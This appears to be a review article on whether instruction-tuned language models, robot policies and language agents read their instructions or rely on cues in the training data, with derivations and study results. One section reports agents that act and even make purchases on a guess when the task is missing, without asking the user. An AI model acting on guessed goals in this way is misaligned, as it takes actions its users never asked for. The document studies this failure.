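# Do instruction-tuned language models follow instructions or rely on cues in the data?

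## What instruction tuning is, and the rival explanations of its success

In instruction tuning, developers take a language model that can only continue text and train it further on pairs of instructions and desired responses, usually across many tasks. Afterwards the model answers requests, and it often does well on kinds of tasks that were not in the training pairs. One natural explanation is that the model has learned to work out what a person wants from an instruction. A rival explanation is that it relies on output formats, label words, worked examples and typical inputs, which also carry information about the wanted answer and could also let it score well.

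### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, it learns only to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The result is a base model, and the text that someone gives it to continue is a prompt. A base model can complete "The French word for dog is" because the right answer is the most likely continuation. But an instruction such as "Translate this sentence into French" has other plausible continuations, such as the next instruction on an exercise sheet. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted that the base model GPT-3 did much worse on reading comprehension and question answering without worked examples in the prompt than with them. They suggested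 that prompts without examples may be too unlike the pretraining text.

Researchers in this field have names for the parts of a prompt. The task definition describes the task in words, for instance "Decide whether the review is positive or negative". Demonstrations are worked examples, here two or three reviews with the right answers. The input is the material to work on, here a new review. In a classification task, the label space is the set of permitted answers, here "positive" and "negative". The sample definition contains both labels, so a model could get the permitted answers from it and ignore the rest of the sentence.

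Fine-tuning means continuing the training of a base model on a smaller and more specific collection. For instruction tuning the collection holds N examples, each with an instruction I, an input x and a desired response y, and the developers adjust the model to make this average as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | Iᵢ, xᵢ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The term p_θ(yᵢ | Iᵢ, xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the desired response yᵢ after the instruction Iᵢ and the input xᵢ. The logarithm of 1 is zero, and the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number. The minus sign makes these values positive, so an example adds more to the sum when the model gives the desired response a lower probability. If the desired response is "positive", the example adds about 0.11 when the model gives that response a probability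 of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. For a response of several tokens, the log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, each computed given the earlier tokens.

The instruction and the input are to the right of the bar, so the model conditions on them but is not trained to predict them. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that its model never learns to generate the input. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) proposes computing the loss on the instruction tokens as well. In both versions, the objective depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, not on how it arrives at them.

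Current developers add further stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows supervised fine-tuning with training on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and then with reinforcement learning in which a rule-based program checks the answers. The collections have also grown. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used the open model Olmo 3's recipe of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 137,000 of the fine-tuning examples are categorized as precise instruction following.

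### How ordinary datasets became instructed tasks

The experiments that started the field reused existing data. Researchers already had hundreds of labelled datasets, each made for a single task, but the datasets didn't state the task in words. Wei and his co-workers at Google took 62 of them and wrote ten templates for each. A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from the dataset. To add variety, up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a dataset for judging film reviews also produced requests to write a film review. They called the tuned model, which has 137 billion parameters, FLAN.

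Webson and colleagues let outside contributors write templates, and 36 people produced 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. For language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, an input template puts the two sentences into a question about whether the second is true if the first is. A matching target template turns the dataset's numerical labels into "yes", "maybe" and "no". The model T0 was trained on a subset of these prompts.

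Short templates leave out many details of a task. In *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022), Wang, Mishra and colleagues wanted definitions complete enough for an average speaker to do the task from the text alone, and they had reviewers check for this. Their collection has 1,616 tasks of 76 types. The definitions average 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 in FLAN, and come with positive and negative examples, with explanations. The collection grew out of an earlier one with 61 tasks, described in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021). The instructions in that earlier collection also listed things to avoid. One source dataset can yield many tasks. For example, *LINGO* (2023) counts twelve in Super-NaturalInstructions that come from the inference dataset SNLI, including classification, text modification and writing deliberately wrong answers.

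To test whether instruction tuning helps with new tasks, researchers keep some tasks out of training. Holding out a single dataset is not enough, because a training dataset may pose the same task, as two sentiment datasets do. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters and trained a separate model for each test cluster, leaving that whole cluster out of training. When they tested inference, they also removed the paraphrase datasets because they were too similar. T0's developers held out the same four tasks throughout: inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the sense of a word, and completing sentences. Super-NaturalInstructions sets aside 154 tasks, 119 of them in English, and drops every training task that shares a source dataset with a test task, which leaves 757 training tasks for the English track. Its developers write the requirement as M(I_t, x)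 = y, meaning that the model M must produce y from an input x and the instruction I_t for an unseen task t. I_t includes demonstrations as well as the task definition, so a correct output alone does not show which of the two the model relied on.

All three projects found that tuning improved results on held-out tasks, but what the improvement means depends partly on how they scored the answers. FLAN's classification prompts end with a list of the permitted answers. T0's evaluation picks whichever permitted answer the model gives the highest probability, so no other answer is possible. In both designs, the experimenters supply the permitted answers for the unseen task. Super-NaturalInstructions lets the model write freely and measures word overlap with the reference answer. It also reports two crude baselines, one that copies the output of a random demonstration and one that copies the input.

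A second line of work does not divide its data into tasks. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, distinguish models meant to generalise to unseen tasks from models meant to generalise to unseen instructions. FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct (trained on Super-NaturalInstructions) are in the first group. Alpaca, a chat-style model from 2023, is in the second. It was trained on 52,000 varied instructions and tested on 252 others of the kind that users write. Such a test covers far more of what people ask for, but an instruction can have new wording while the request itself closely resembles others in the training data. Kung and Peng therefore do not count it as a test on unseen tasks, and evidence about one kind of generalisation does not settle whether a model is capable of the other.

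### Shortcuts

The concern that a model may get right answers for the wrong reasons predates instruction tuning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A shortcut works on test data drawn in the same way as the training data, because the same accidental regularities appear in both, but fails on data that differ systematically and break those regularities. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. It classifies new images of this kind easily but performs at chance once the positions change, because it learned position rather than shape, and both predicted the label equally well in training.

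Natural language inference is a well-studied example of a task whose data contains such cues. The crowd workers who wrote the SNLI dataset saw a sentence, the premise, and wrote three others: one that must be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that cannot be. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the premises. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers' wording had given it cues. For example, words of negation signal contradiction throughout the data, as when a worker contradicted a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set by whether the classifier had chosen the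 right label. One of the best inference models of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The model had therefore learned something beyond these cues, though less than its overall score suggested.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) argue that a model may keep a crude rule because, if the rule is usually right, little loss remains to push the model towards a better one. In MNLI, a similar dataset, they counted 2,158 training examples that support the rule "a sentence made up of the premise's words follows from the premise" and 261 that contradict it. Sentences written by language models also contain such traces. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's invented sentences alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on sentences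 by GPT-4.

In instruction tuning, the instruction can end up in the position of the premise that the classifier never saw. The training objective makes it possible to say when. On a given collection, the lowest average loss open to a model that reads both instruction and input is H(y | I, x), the uncertainty about the response that remains once both are known. For a model that ignores the instruction the floor is H(y | x). The difference,

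H(y | x) − H(y | I, x),

is all that training can gain from the instruction. If every film review in the collection comes with a request for its sentiment and every pair of sentences with a question about inference, the input alone settles the task and the difference is zero. Adding more tasks does not help if each brings its own recognisable inputs. What helps is to place similar inputs under different instructions, as the twelve tasks built from SNLI do to some extent. A difference of zero still does not prove that a model ignores instructions. Tuning starts from a base model, which has met the word "translate" many times, and it may keep and strengthen a connection that the tuning data never required.

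### Three explanations and one film review

The most common explanation for success on held-out tasks is instruction use, which means that when the instruction's meaning changes and the input stays the same, the response changes in the right way. Webson and colleagues called this the leading hypothesis in 2021 but declined to endorse it, because experiments had begun to cast doubt on whether a prompt's meaning mattered. They claimed only that prompts are a convenient format for training on many tasks. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) still takes the hypothesis for granted and attributes the strong results on unseen tasks to the model's understanding of the instruction.

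Another possibility is that the model works out the task from the demonstrations or from the input. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, showed that base models can do this. They gave models demonstrations from 16 classification datasets and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". The model could then learn nothing from how texts and labels were paired, but it could still see the kind of text and the label words. With eight demonstrations, these were enough for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters to beat random guessing by about 10 points. It could recognise the task as sentiment classification, for example, and use what it had learned in pretraining. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models could also learn the pairing from the demonstrations. They must have done so when Pan and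 colleagues removed the task description from the prompt and used arbitrary numbers as labels, because the models still matched their ordinary performance, although they needed 16 demonstrations to do it.

Inferring a task from demonstrations or from the input is a real ability. Someone who finds a column of sums with the first two worked out can finish the page without an instruction. A model with this ability can succeed on a task that its tuning never included, provided that the demonstrations or the input reveal what the task is. But the model is not using the instruction, because its response would stay the same if only the instruction were replaced.

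The remaining explanation is that the model uses a shortcut, which is a rule that works on data like the training data but does not depend on the instruction. One such rule is "Answer with one of the two usual words." A shortcut fails when the instruction calls for a different answer from the one the rule gives. Unlike task inference, it does not require the model to identify any task.

An example shows how the three explanations differ. Suppose the tuning data contained only film reviews with requests to classify them as positive or negative, and consider the review "The plot drags, but the two leads are superb and I left smiling".

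| Prompt, followed by the review | Instruction use | Task inference from demonstrations or input | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive or negative? | "positive" | "positive" | "positive" |
| Translate this review into French. | a French version | "positive" | "positive" |
| Count the words in this review. | "13" | "positive" | "positive" |
| Count the words in this review, after two demonstrations of reviews translated into French | "13" | a French version | "positive" |

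The top row represents an ordinary test on new reviews. All three explanations predict the same answer there, so adding more reviews would not help tell them apart. The next two rows test whether a model uses the instruction. A model that replies "12" when asked for a count has miscounted, but it has used the instruction. All three predictions differ only in the bottom row, where the demonstrations and the instruction disagree. A real model might fit more than one column, for example by following familiar instructions but relying on the look of the input when the instruction is unfamiliar.

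In an experiment close to this example, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual base model with 13 billion parameters, on a single inference dataset whose answers are "True" and "False". They then gave it other tasks, each with one demonstration in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of these two words more than 99% of the time on prompts for English-to-German translation. The demonstration translation in the prompt had almost no effect. This fits the shortcut explanation and counts against the other two explanations for this model.

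In the same experiment, the model first learned which words to answer with, and only later when each was right. To isolate how the model learns the format, Wang, Si and their co-workers shuffled the labels, so that the answers were still "True" and "False" but no longer depended on the input. At the first step, the training update on the real data pointed in nearly the same direction as the update on the shuffled data (a cosine similarity close to 1). By step 400, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2.

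Tuning on one dataset is an extreme case. Training on a mixture such as FLAN's discourages a two-word rule, because the rule fails on every other task in the mixture. But a model could still learn a longer rule of the same kind, in which it recognises the dataset from the look of its inputs and answers in that dataset's format. On a held-out task, a model using this rule would lack only the permitted answers, and FLAN's classification prompts list these at the end.

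## When the input already gives away the task

A collection in which all film reviews come with the same request is an extreme case. In real collections, a few reviews might instead come with a request for a French translation, and a model that ignores instructions will do badly on those. How much this raises its training loss depends on how well the input alone predicts the instruction, and a short derivation gives an upper limit on the increase.

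### How much the loss can reward reading the instruction

Let T stand for the instruction, X for the input and Y for the response. The entropy H(T|X) measures how uncertain the instruction remains for someone who sees only the input. It is zero bits when the input settles the instruction and one bit when two instructions are equally likely. The gap between the lowest loss without the instruction and the lowest loss with it has a name in information theory, the conditional mutual information of Y and T given X:

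I(Y;T|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|T,X)

The total uncertainty about instruction and response together is the same whichever of the two one counts first:

H(T|X) + H(Y|T,X) = H(Y|X) + H(T|X,Y)

Moving terms across gives the limit:

I(Y;T|X) = H(T|X) − H(T|X,Y) ≤ H(T|X)

The last step holds because the entropy of a discrete choice is never negative. So seeing the instruction cannot reduce the loss by more than the uncertainty there was about the instruction.

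Suppose 98% of the film reviews come with a request for their sentiment and 2% with a request for a French translation. Then H(T|X) is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits, so reading the instruction can reduce a model's average loss by at most 0.14 bits per response. Raising the probability of a correct one-word answer from 0.9 to 1 reduces the loss by about the same amount. The limit is 0.47 bits with a 90 to 10 split and 1 bit with an even split.

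A model that ignores the instruction gets its lowest average loss here by giving the sentiment label a probability of 0.98 and the French translation 0.02. Its loss is then 0.03 bits above the minimum on each sentiment request and 5.6 bits above it on each translation request, which averages to only 0.14 bits per request. But if the model always outputs its most probable response, it fails every translation request.

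The limit applies to the whole response, however long. The first French word already reveals that the task is translation, so the later words are no harder to predict without the instruction. Over a 100-token response, 0.14 bits averages 0.0014 bits per token. The benefit of reading the instruction can also be smaller than the limit. If the two instructions are different wordings of the sentiment question, they call for the same response, so reading them doesn't help predict it, even when both are equally common.

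This result bounds the average reduction in loss from using the instruction, but it does not determine which solution training finds. Even when the average reduction is only 0.14 bits, each translation request produces a large error that pushes the model to tell the two requests apart. The base model may also already use instructions to some extent, in which case training only has to preserve that ability. But when H(T|X) is exactly zero, the loss can be equally low whether or not the model uses instructions, so nothing in the data preserves the ability. Giving similar inputs different instructions helps because it raises H(T|X).

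The figures above depend on what counts as the same input. Most reviews occur only once in a collection, so a model with a perfect memory could recall the instruction that came with each. The figures instead treat all reviews as one kind of input, which is closer to what matters for new reviews.

### Robots trained without the instruction

The data used to train robots comes close to the extreme case. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text and fine-tune it on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the same task many times in the same scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that a demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, and that an image with a drawer in view will probably come with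 an instruction to open or close it. They write ε for the small uncertainty that remains and derive the same limit for a policy, the part of a robot's software that chooses its actions:

L(image and instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(image and instruction) + ε

Here L is the lowest achievable loss. Xu and colleagues then argue that training will end at the image-only policy because it is simpler. The inequality does not establish this second step, which is a claim about how training behaves.

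To find out how far a policy gets on images alone, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one with the instruction hidden and compared it with the same architecture trained normally. Both policies used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, together with a component that generates movements. The first two of their three pilot experiments used simulated robots that handle household objects, with these success rates:

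| Benchmark | Trained with the instruction | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On RoboCasa, including the instruction raised the success rate by about three percentage points, which is hardly more than chance could produce with 50 trials per task. In the Spatial, Object and Long parts of LIBERO, each scene goes with a single task, and the image-only policy did nearly as well as the policy that also received the instruction, or slightly better. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene goes with several tasks. For example, when the scene contains a bowl, a stove and a drawer, the task may be to put the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. A policy that could perform all ten Goal tasks but had to guess which was wanted would succeed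 about 10% of the time, close to the 9.8% that Lian and co-workers measured for the image-only policy.

The third pilot experiment used two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The image-only policy reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy that also saw instructions. Lian's group describes these losses as comparable, although 0.13 is about 60% higher. The loss measures squared error in the movements, so it cannot be converted into bits. In SimplerEnv, a simulation with unfamiliar scenes, the image-only policy almost never succeeded, while a policy trained with instructions in the same framework succeeded in 55.2% of trials. The instructions clearly helped there, but the experiment does not show whether the image-only policy failed to identify the task or failed to cope with the new images.

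These results show that a policy can do well on most of these benchmarks without the instruction. Lian and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that standard policies often ignore language. But they hid the instruction from a separately trained policy, so they did not test whether the normal one ignored it. The normal policy scored 97.4% on LIBERO Goal, where the image leaves the task open, so it used the instruction at least there.

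LangForce is also the name of their training method. For a single example, it tries to increase

log p(Y|X,T) − log p(Y|X) = log p(T|X,Y) − log p(T|X)

where Y is now the robot's action. Averaged over the data, this quantity is the conditional mutual information from the derivation above. The method cannot add information that the demonstrations lack, but it gives extra weight to the little that they contain. In practice the model processes each example twice. It summarises the scene in 64 special tokens, which stand before the instruction on one pass and after it on the other. Because a token can draw only on earlier tokens, the summary on the first pass contains no language. An additional loss term then rewards summaries from which the model can predict the instruction better than from the image alone.

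LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. The special tokens alone gave 57.5%, and the two passes without the additional term gave 61.3%, so that term accounts for a little under half of the gain. Just training the policy to predict the instruction from the image gave only 56.9%, which makes sense because it strengthens the link from scene to instruction that caused the problem.

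In *APT*, which presents a rival method, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that changes either the instruction or the positions of objects. LangForce did better than the widely used policy π0.5 when the instruction changed, but its success fell sharply when the objects moved and the instruction stayed the same. They suggest that the stronger tie to language had suppressed visual information the policy needed.

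### The same data with different models

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that policies trained on the same demonstrations can differ in whether they take the shortcut, so the data alone does not decide it. They used two LIBERO Spatial tasks and showed each from its own camera angle throughout training, so that the angle gave the task away. In testing, they swapped the angles. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl that matched the camera angle than to the bowl specified in the instruction.

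When the difference in angle was largest, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of the swapped trials, π0.5 in 100%, and SmolVLA, a much smaller model, in none. The uncertainty H(T|X) was the same for all three, practically zero. SmolVLA still completed the instructed task in only 10% of the swapped trials, so a policy that avoids the shortcut may fail in some other way. When Gerigk's group gave SmolVLA an older version of its vision-language model, the shortcut rate rose to 45%, though it varied widely between training runs. The strength of the cue also mattered on a real robot, where SmolVLA with the older model followed the colour of a cup in 17.5% of trials, and in 100% when a towel in the background also matched the task.

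To find where the cue enters, Gerigk and colleagues blocked individual streams of information, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model's internal representation of the action moved towards the instructed task or the one suggested by the camera angle. In the early layers, images pushed it towards the camera angle's task. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, but in models prone to the shortcut the correction was weak or in the wrong direction. Language also had more influence at the start of fine-tuning in policies previously trained on robot actions. Earlier training therefore affects whether a model follows the instruction or the camera angle when the new data fits both.

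To remove this shortcut, Gerigk and co-workers use task scrubbing, which trains a small classifier to identify the task from the image representation while adjusting that representation to make the classifier fail. For π0, it reduced the shortcut rate from 99% to zero and raised success in swapped trials from 0% to 48%. For π0.5, it worked in two of three training runs. A classifier trained afterwards could still recover the task from the images. Gerigk and co-workers think task scrubbing kept this information but made the images a less stable guide than the instruction during training.

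### When the instruction retrieves a memorised movement

A policy can also fail in the opposite way, by relying on the instruction and ignoring the image. Swapping the image and instruction in the derivation gives I(Y;X|T) ≤ H(X|T). If the object named in an instruction was always in the same place during training, the instruction predicts where to reach, and using the image to locate the object reduces the loss very little.

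In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction unchanged. Five of the models closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials, but it too usually went to the old place.

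This could still be a habit tied to the scene, so Zhang and co-workers kept a scene fixed and asked for a different object in it. Three models, including SmolVLA, still went to the location of the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5, went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes, even though it now stood elsewhere. The instruction works like a key that retrieves a memorised movement in these three models. A test that checks only whether the response changes with the instruction would count them as using the instruction, although the new response is wrong.

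In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement by two routes. It can influence the action tokens directly, or the object's name can influence the image tokens, which then influence the action tokens and let the policy act on where the object is. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route separately and counted only reaches to the moved object that a memorised location could not explain. With both routes open, the policy made 29 such reaches in 200 trials. It made none when the route through the image was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked. In the original scenes, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the conflict between the routes.

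They then built a correction that works while the policy runs. At each step it computes how much each route changes the predicted movement, then amplifies the image route's contribution and subtracts the direct route's. On the LIBERO-PRO Object tasks with moved objects, the correction raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. π0.5 therefore already had some of the ability it seemed to lack. The correction did not help with objects such as the barbecue sauce, whose name π0.5 did not reliably connect with the right part of the image.

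### Language agents with no task description

A language agent is a language model that acts step by step in an environment. It chooses each action based on a task description, the history of its actions and the latest observation. After a few steps, the history and the observation may already suggest what to do next.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They took 400 situations from the middle of recorded episodes and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the history, the observation and the available actions as they were. The prompt asked the model to write down its thinking and then either act or ask the user a question. Each of five models answered every situation ten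 times. The table gives the share of responses in which it acted:

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the remaining responses were requests for the task, and a few fitted neither category. ScienceWorld has a built-in command for requesting the task, which may partly explain why GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek acted less often there.

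Liu's group also sorted the situations by whether the history pointed to an obvious next step. An agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe has one, but an agent that has just picked up the phone could take it anywhere. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious and 28.9% when it was not. The difference was often slight for the two smaller Qwen models because they nearly always acted. The sorting for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld was exploratory, with human review after the fact, so these comparisons are less reliable than the totals.

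Acting without a task description is not always a mistake. The recorded episodes came from agents with real goals, and the history contains clues about them. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no goal, reasoned that the earlier click on a grey curtain must have had a purpose, and bought the curtain. The inference may well have been right, but the model bought something on a guess when it could have responded with a question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those responses it acknowledged that the requirements were missing. The judge, GPT-5.4, rated all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details.

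The "xxxx" test removes the instruction rather than changing its meaning, so it cannot show whether the models would have followed a real one. Liu and colleagues also ran complete episodes with incomplete or contradictory descriptions, for example by leaving out which box an object should go into. The agent could ask for what was missing but asked nothing in 82.2% of these episodes. Guessing measurably lowered success here. GPT-5.6-Sol's success in ScienceWorld was 84.0% with the full description and 52.0% with the flawed one. Of the 62 episodes that it completed only with the full description, 59 contained no question.

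### What fine-tuning does to the task description

The bound may explain this behaviour. If the history usually predicts the next action in the demonstrations, fine-tuning rewards an agent very little for checking the task. To observe this process during training, Liu's group took seven open models that could already follow instructions, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on complete episodes from each environment.

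Liu and co-workers also measured attention, the process by which each token in these models collects information from earlier tokens. Attention weights, which sum to one, set the proportions. The team measured the attention from the tokens of a fixed response to each token of the task description, averaged over the whole network. Over 800 training steps, this attention declined overall, while attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, attention to the task fell in most of the network's attention heads, the units that compute the weights. Because the texts stayed the same throughout, the change must come from the model.

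Attention weights show where a part of the network reads from directly, but not how much the response depends on what it reads. Liu's group notes that after the model has read the task description once, later tokens can pass on information about the task. A small weight can also matter if the content it brings in strongly affects the output, and an average over hundreds of heads can hide the few with the most influence. In two examples from the robot studies, attention and behaviour did not change together. When Zhang's group blocked the direct route in π0.5, reaches to the moved object more than doubled, but the action tokens' attention to that object hardly changed. Gerigk's group trained policies with a penalty on attention to the image, but π0 still took the visual shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

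A better test is to change the instruction and see whether the response changes. Liu and co-workers built 458 cases in which they kept the history and observation but substituted a complete new task that made the recorded action wrong. For instance, if the recorded action selects blue on a product page, the new task asks for red. They verified that the new task was achievable and counted how often the model still chose the recorded action.

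In ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B produced the recorded action in 0.6% of responses before fine-tuning and 14.3% after 800 steps. Llama-3.1-8B went from 2.6% to 42.9% and Ministral-8B from 6.0% to 55.0%. The rate rose in every combination of model and environment except Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where it fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. Part of the rise may reflect general learning, since before fine-tuning a model may fail to produce the recorded action simply because it does not know the environment well. But the rates also rose between step 20 and step 800 in the same 20 combinations. After 800 steps, Qwen3-8B still avoided the recorded action in most responses, so fine-tuning had weakened its use of the task description without removing it.

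More varied training did not prevent this. When Liu's group trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, the old action still became more frequent in each, rising from 0.6% to 7.2% in ALFWorld. This is unsurprising given the bound, because a household scene and a shopping page are easy to tell apart. Demonstrations that restate the task before each action did not prevent it either. In one case the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed, had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, which repeated the old action 34.8% of the time in WebShop, up from 10.0%.

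### A penalty for ignoring the task

Liu's group then changed the training loss so that it would reward reading the task. Their method, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), takes a recorded response and computes its average loss per token twice with the same history and observation. L_src is the loss under the original task, and L_rep is the loss under a replacement chosen from the ten most similarly worded tasks in the training set. The ratio of the two measures how much the task matters to the prediction:

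ρ = L_rep / (L_src + 0.00001)

A ratio near 1 means that the model finds the response about equally likely under either task. The method compares ρ with ρ₀, the ratio for the same example before fine-tuning, and adds a penalty when it has fallen:

L = L_SFT + (0.3/B) Σᵢ max(0, log ρ₀,ᵢ − log ρᵢ)

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and B is the number of examples in a training step. As a made-up example, suppose a response starts with a loss of 1.0 under its own task and 1.2 under the replacement task, a ratio of 1.2. Fine-tuning lowers these losses to 0.20 and 0.21, so the ratio falls to 1.05 and the example incurs a penalty of log(1.2/1.05), about 0.13, before weighting. There would be no penalty if the loss under the replacement task had stayed at 0.24 or above.

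Comparing with the starting ratio allows for actions that suit both tasks. Picking up a phone is right whether the task is to put it in the safe or in the drawer, so the model should give that action a high probability under either description. Margin hinge, one of the alternatives that Liu and co-workers tried, would penalize the model for this because it requires a gap of at least 0.5 in the loss for every example.

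They tested all methods on kinds of tasks or products that they had kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of episodes completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Model and environment | Ordinary fine-tuning | Margin hinge | TPNLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 54.9 | 58.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 25.4 | 30.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 47.3 | 47.0 | 51.0 |
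| Qwen3-8B, average | 42.5 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, average | 47.1 | 43.9 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 36.8 | 39.0 | 40.1 |

TPNLL had the highest average for all three models, about three to five and a half points above ordinary fine-tuning. These results come from only three runs, and for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld the 4.5-point gain is about as large as the standard deviation between ordinary fine-tuning runs (4.4). In ScienceWorld, the 6.9-point gain is far larger than the variation between runs, which was below one point for both methods.

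The choice of replacement task mattered. With randomly chosen replacements, Qwen3-8B completed 24.7% of ScienceWorld episodes, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Liu's group suggests that the recorded response is already unlikely under an unrelated task, so the model learns little from the contrast. A similar task forces the model to attend to the detail that distinguishes the two tasks.

TPNLL also made Qwen3-8B less likely to repeat the old action after the task changed, including when the new goal had not appeared in training. A variant for reinforcement learning lowered the rate for Qwen3-4B in WebShop from 34.8% to 28.4%, still nearly three times the 10.0% before training. The penalty trains the model to make a recorded response less likely under another task, but it does not supply the response that task requires.

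## Irrelevant, misleading and reworded prompts

If a model works out its task from the instruction, a wrong instruction should lead to wrong answers. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this prediction on natural language inference with more than 30 templates. Some describe the task, and others ask for something else or remark on zoning laws.

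### Templates for the wrong task

Most of the tests used RTE, an inference dataset with only two answers: "yes" if the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the premise, and "no" if it does not. Always answering "yes" gives a score of 52.7%. Most templates place some text between the two sentences:

| Kind of template | Example of the text between premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | Are we justified in saying that |
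| Moderately misleading | Can that be paraphrased as |
| Extremely misleading | Is this a sports news? |
| Irrelevant | Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. |
| Empty | (no text) |

Webson and Pavlick tested models ranging from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. They also tested three sizes of T5 (the base model for T0), two sizes of T0, and T0++, which was trained on more datasets than T0. Neither T0 nor T0++ was trained on inference tasks.

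In most of the tests, the models first received labelled examples written in the same template. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned the smaller models on 4 to 256 examples and the models with 11 billion parameters on 16. GPT-3 received 16 examples as demonstrations in its prompt. These are the median accuracies with 16 examples:

| Model | Instructive | Irrelevant | Moderately misleading | Extremely misleading |
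|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65.3% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% |
| T5 (11 billion) | 66.8% | 64.3% | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| T0 (11 billion) | 79.4% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| T0++ | 83.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 80.5% |

With examples, no model did significantly better on instructive templates than on irrelevant ones. T5 lost about seven points under both kinds of misleading template, while T0++ lost less than three. Instruction tuning raised accuracy but made the model less sensitive to what the template meant. Most models did worse with empty templates, with T0 falling to 69.9%, so they did not ignore the added text altogether.

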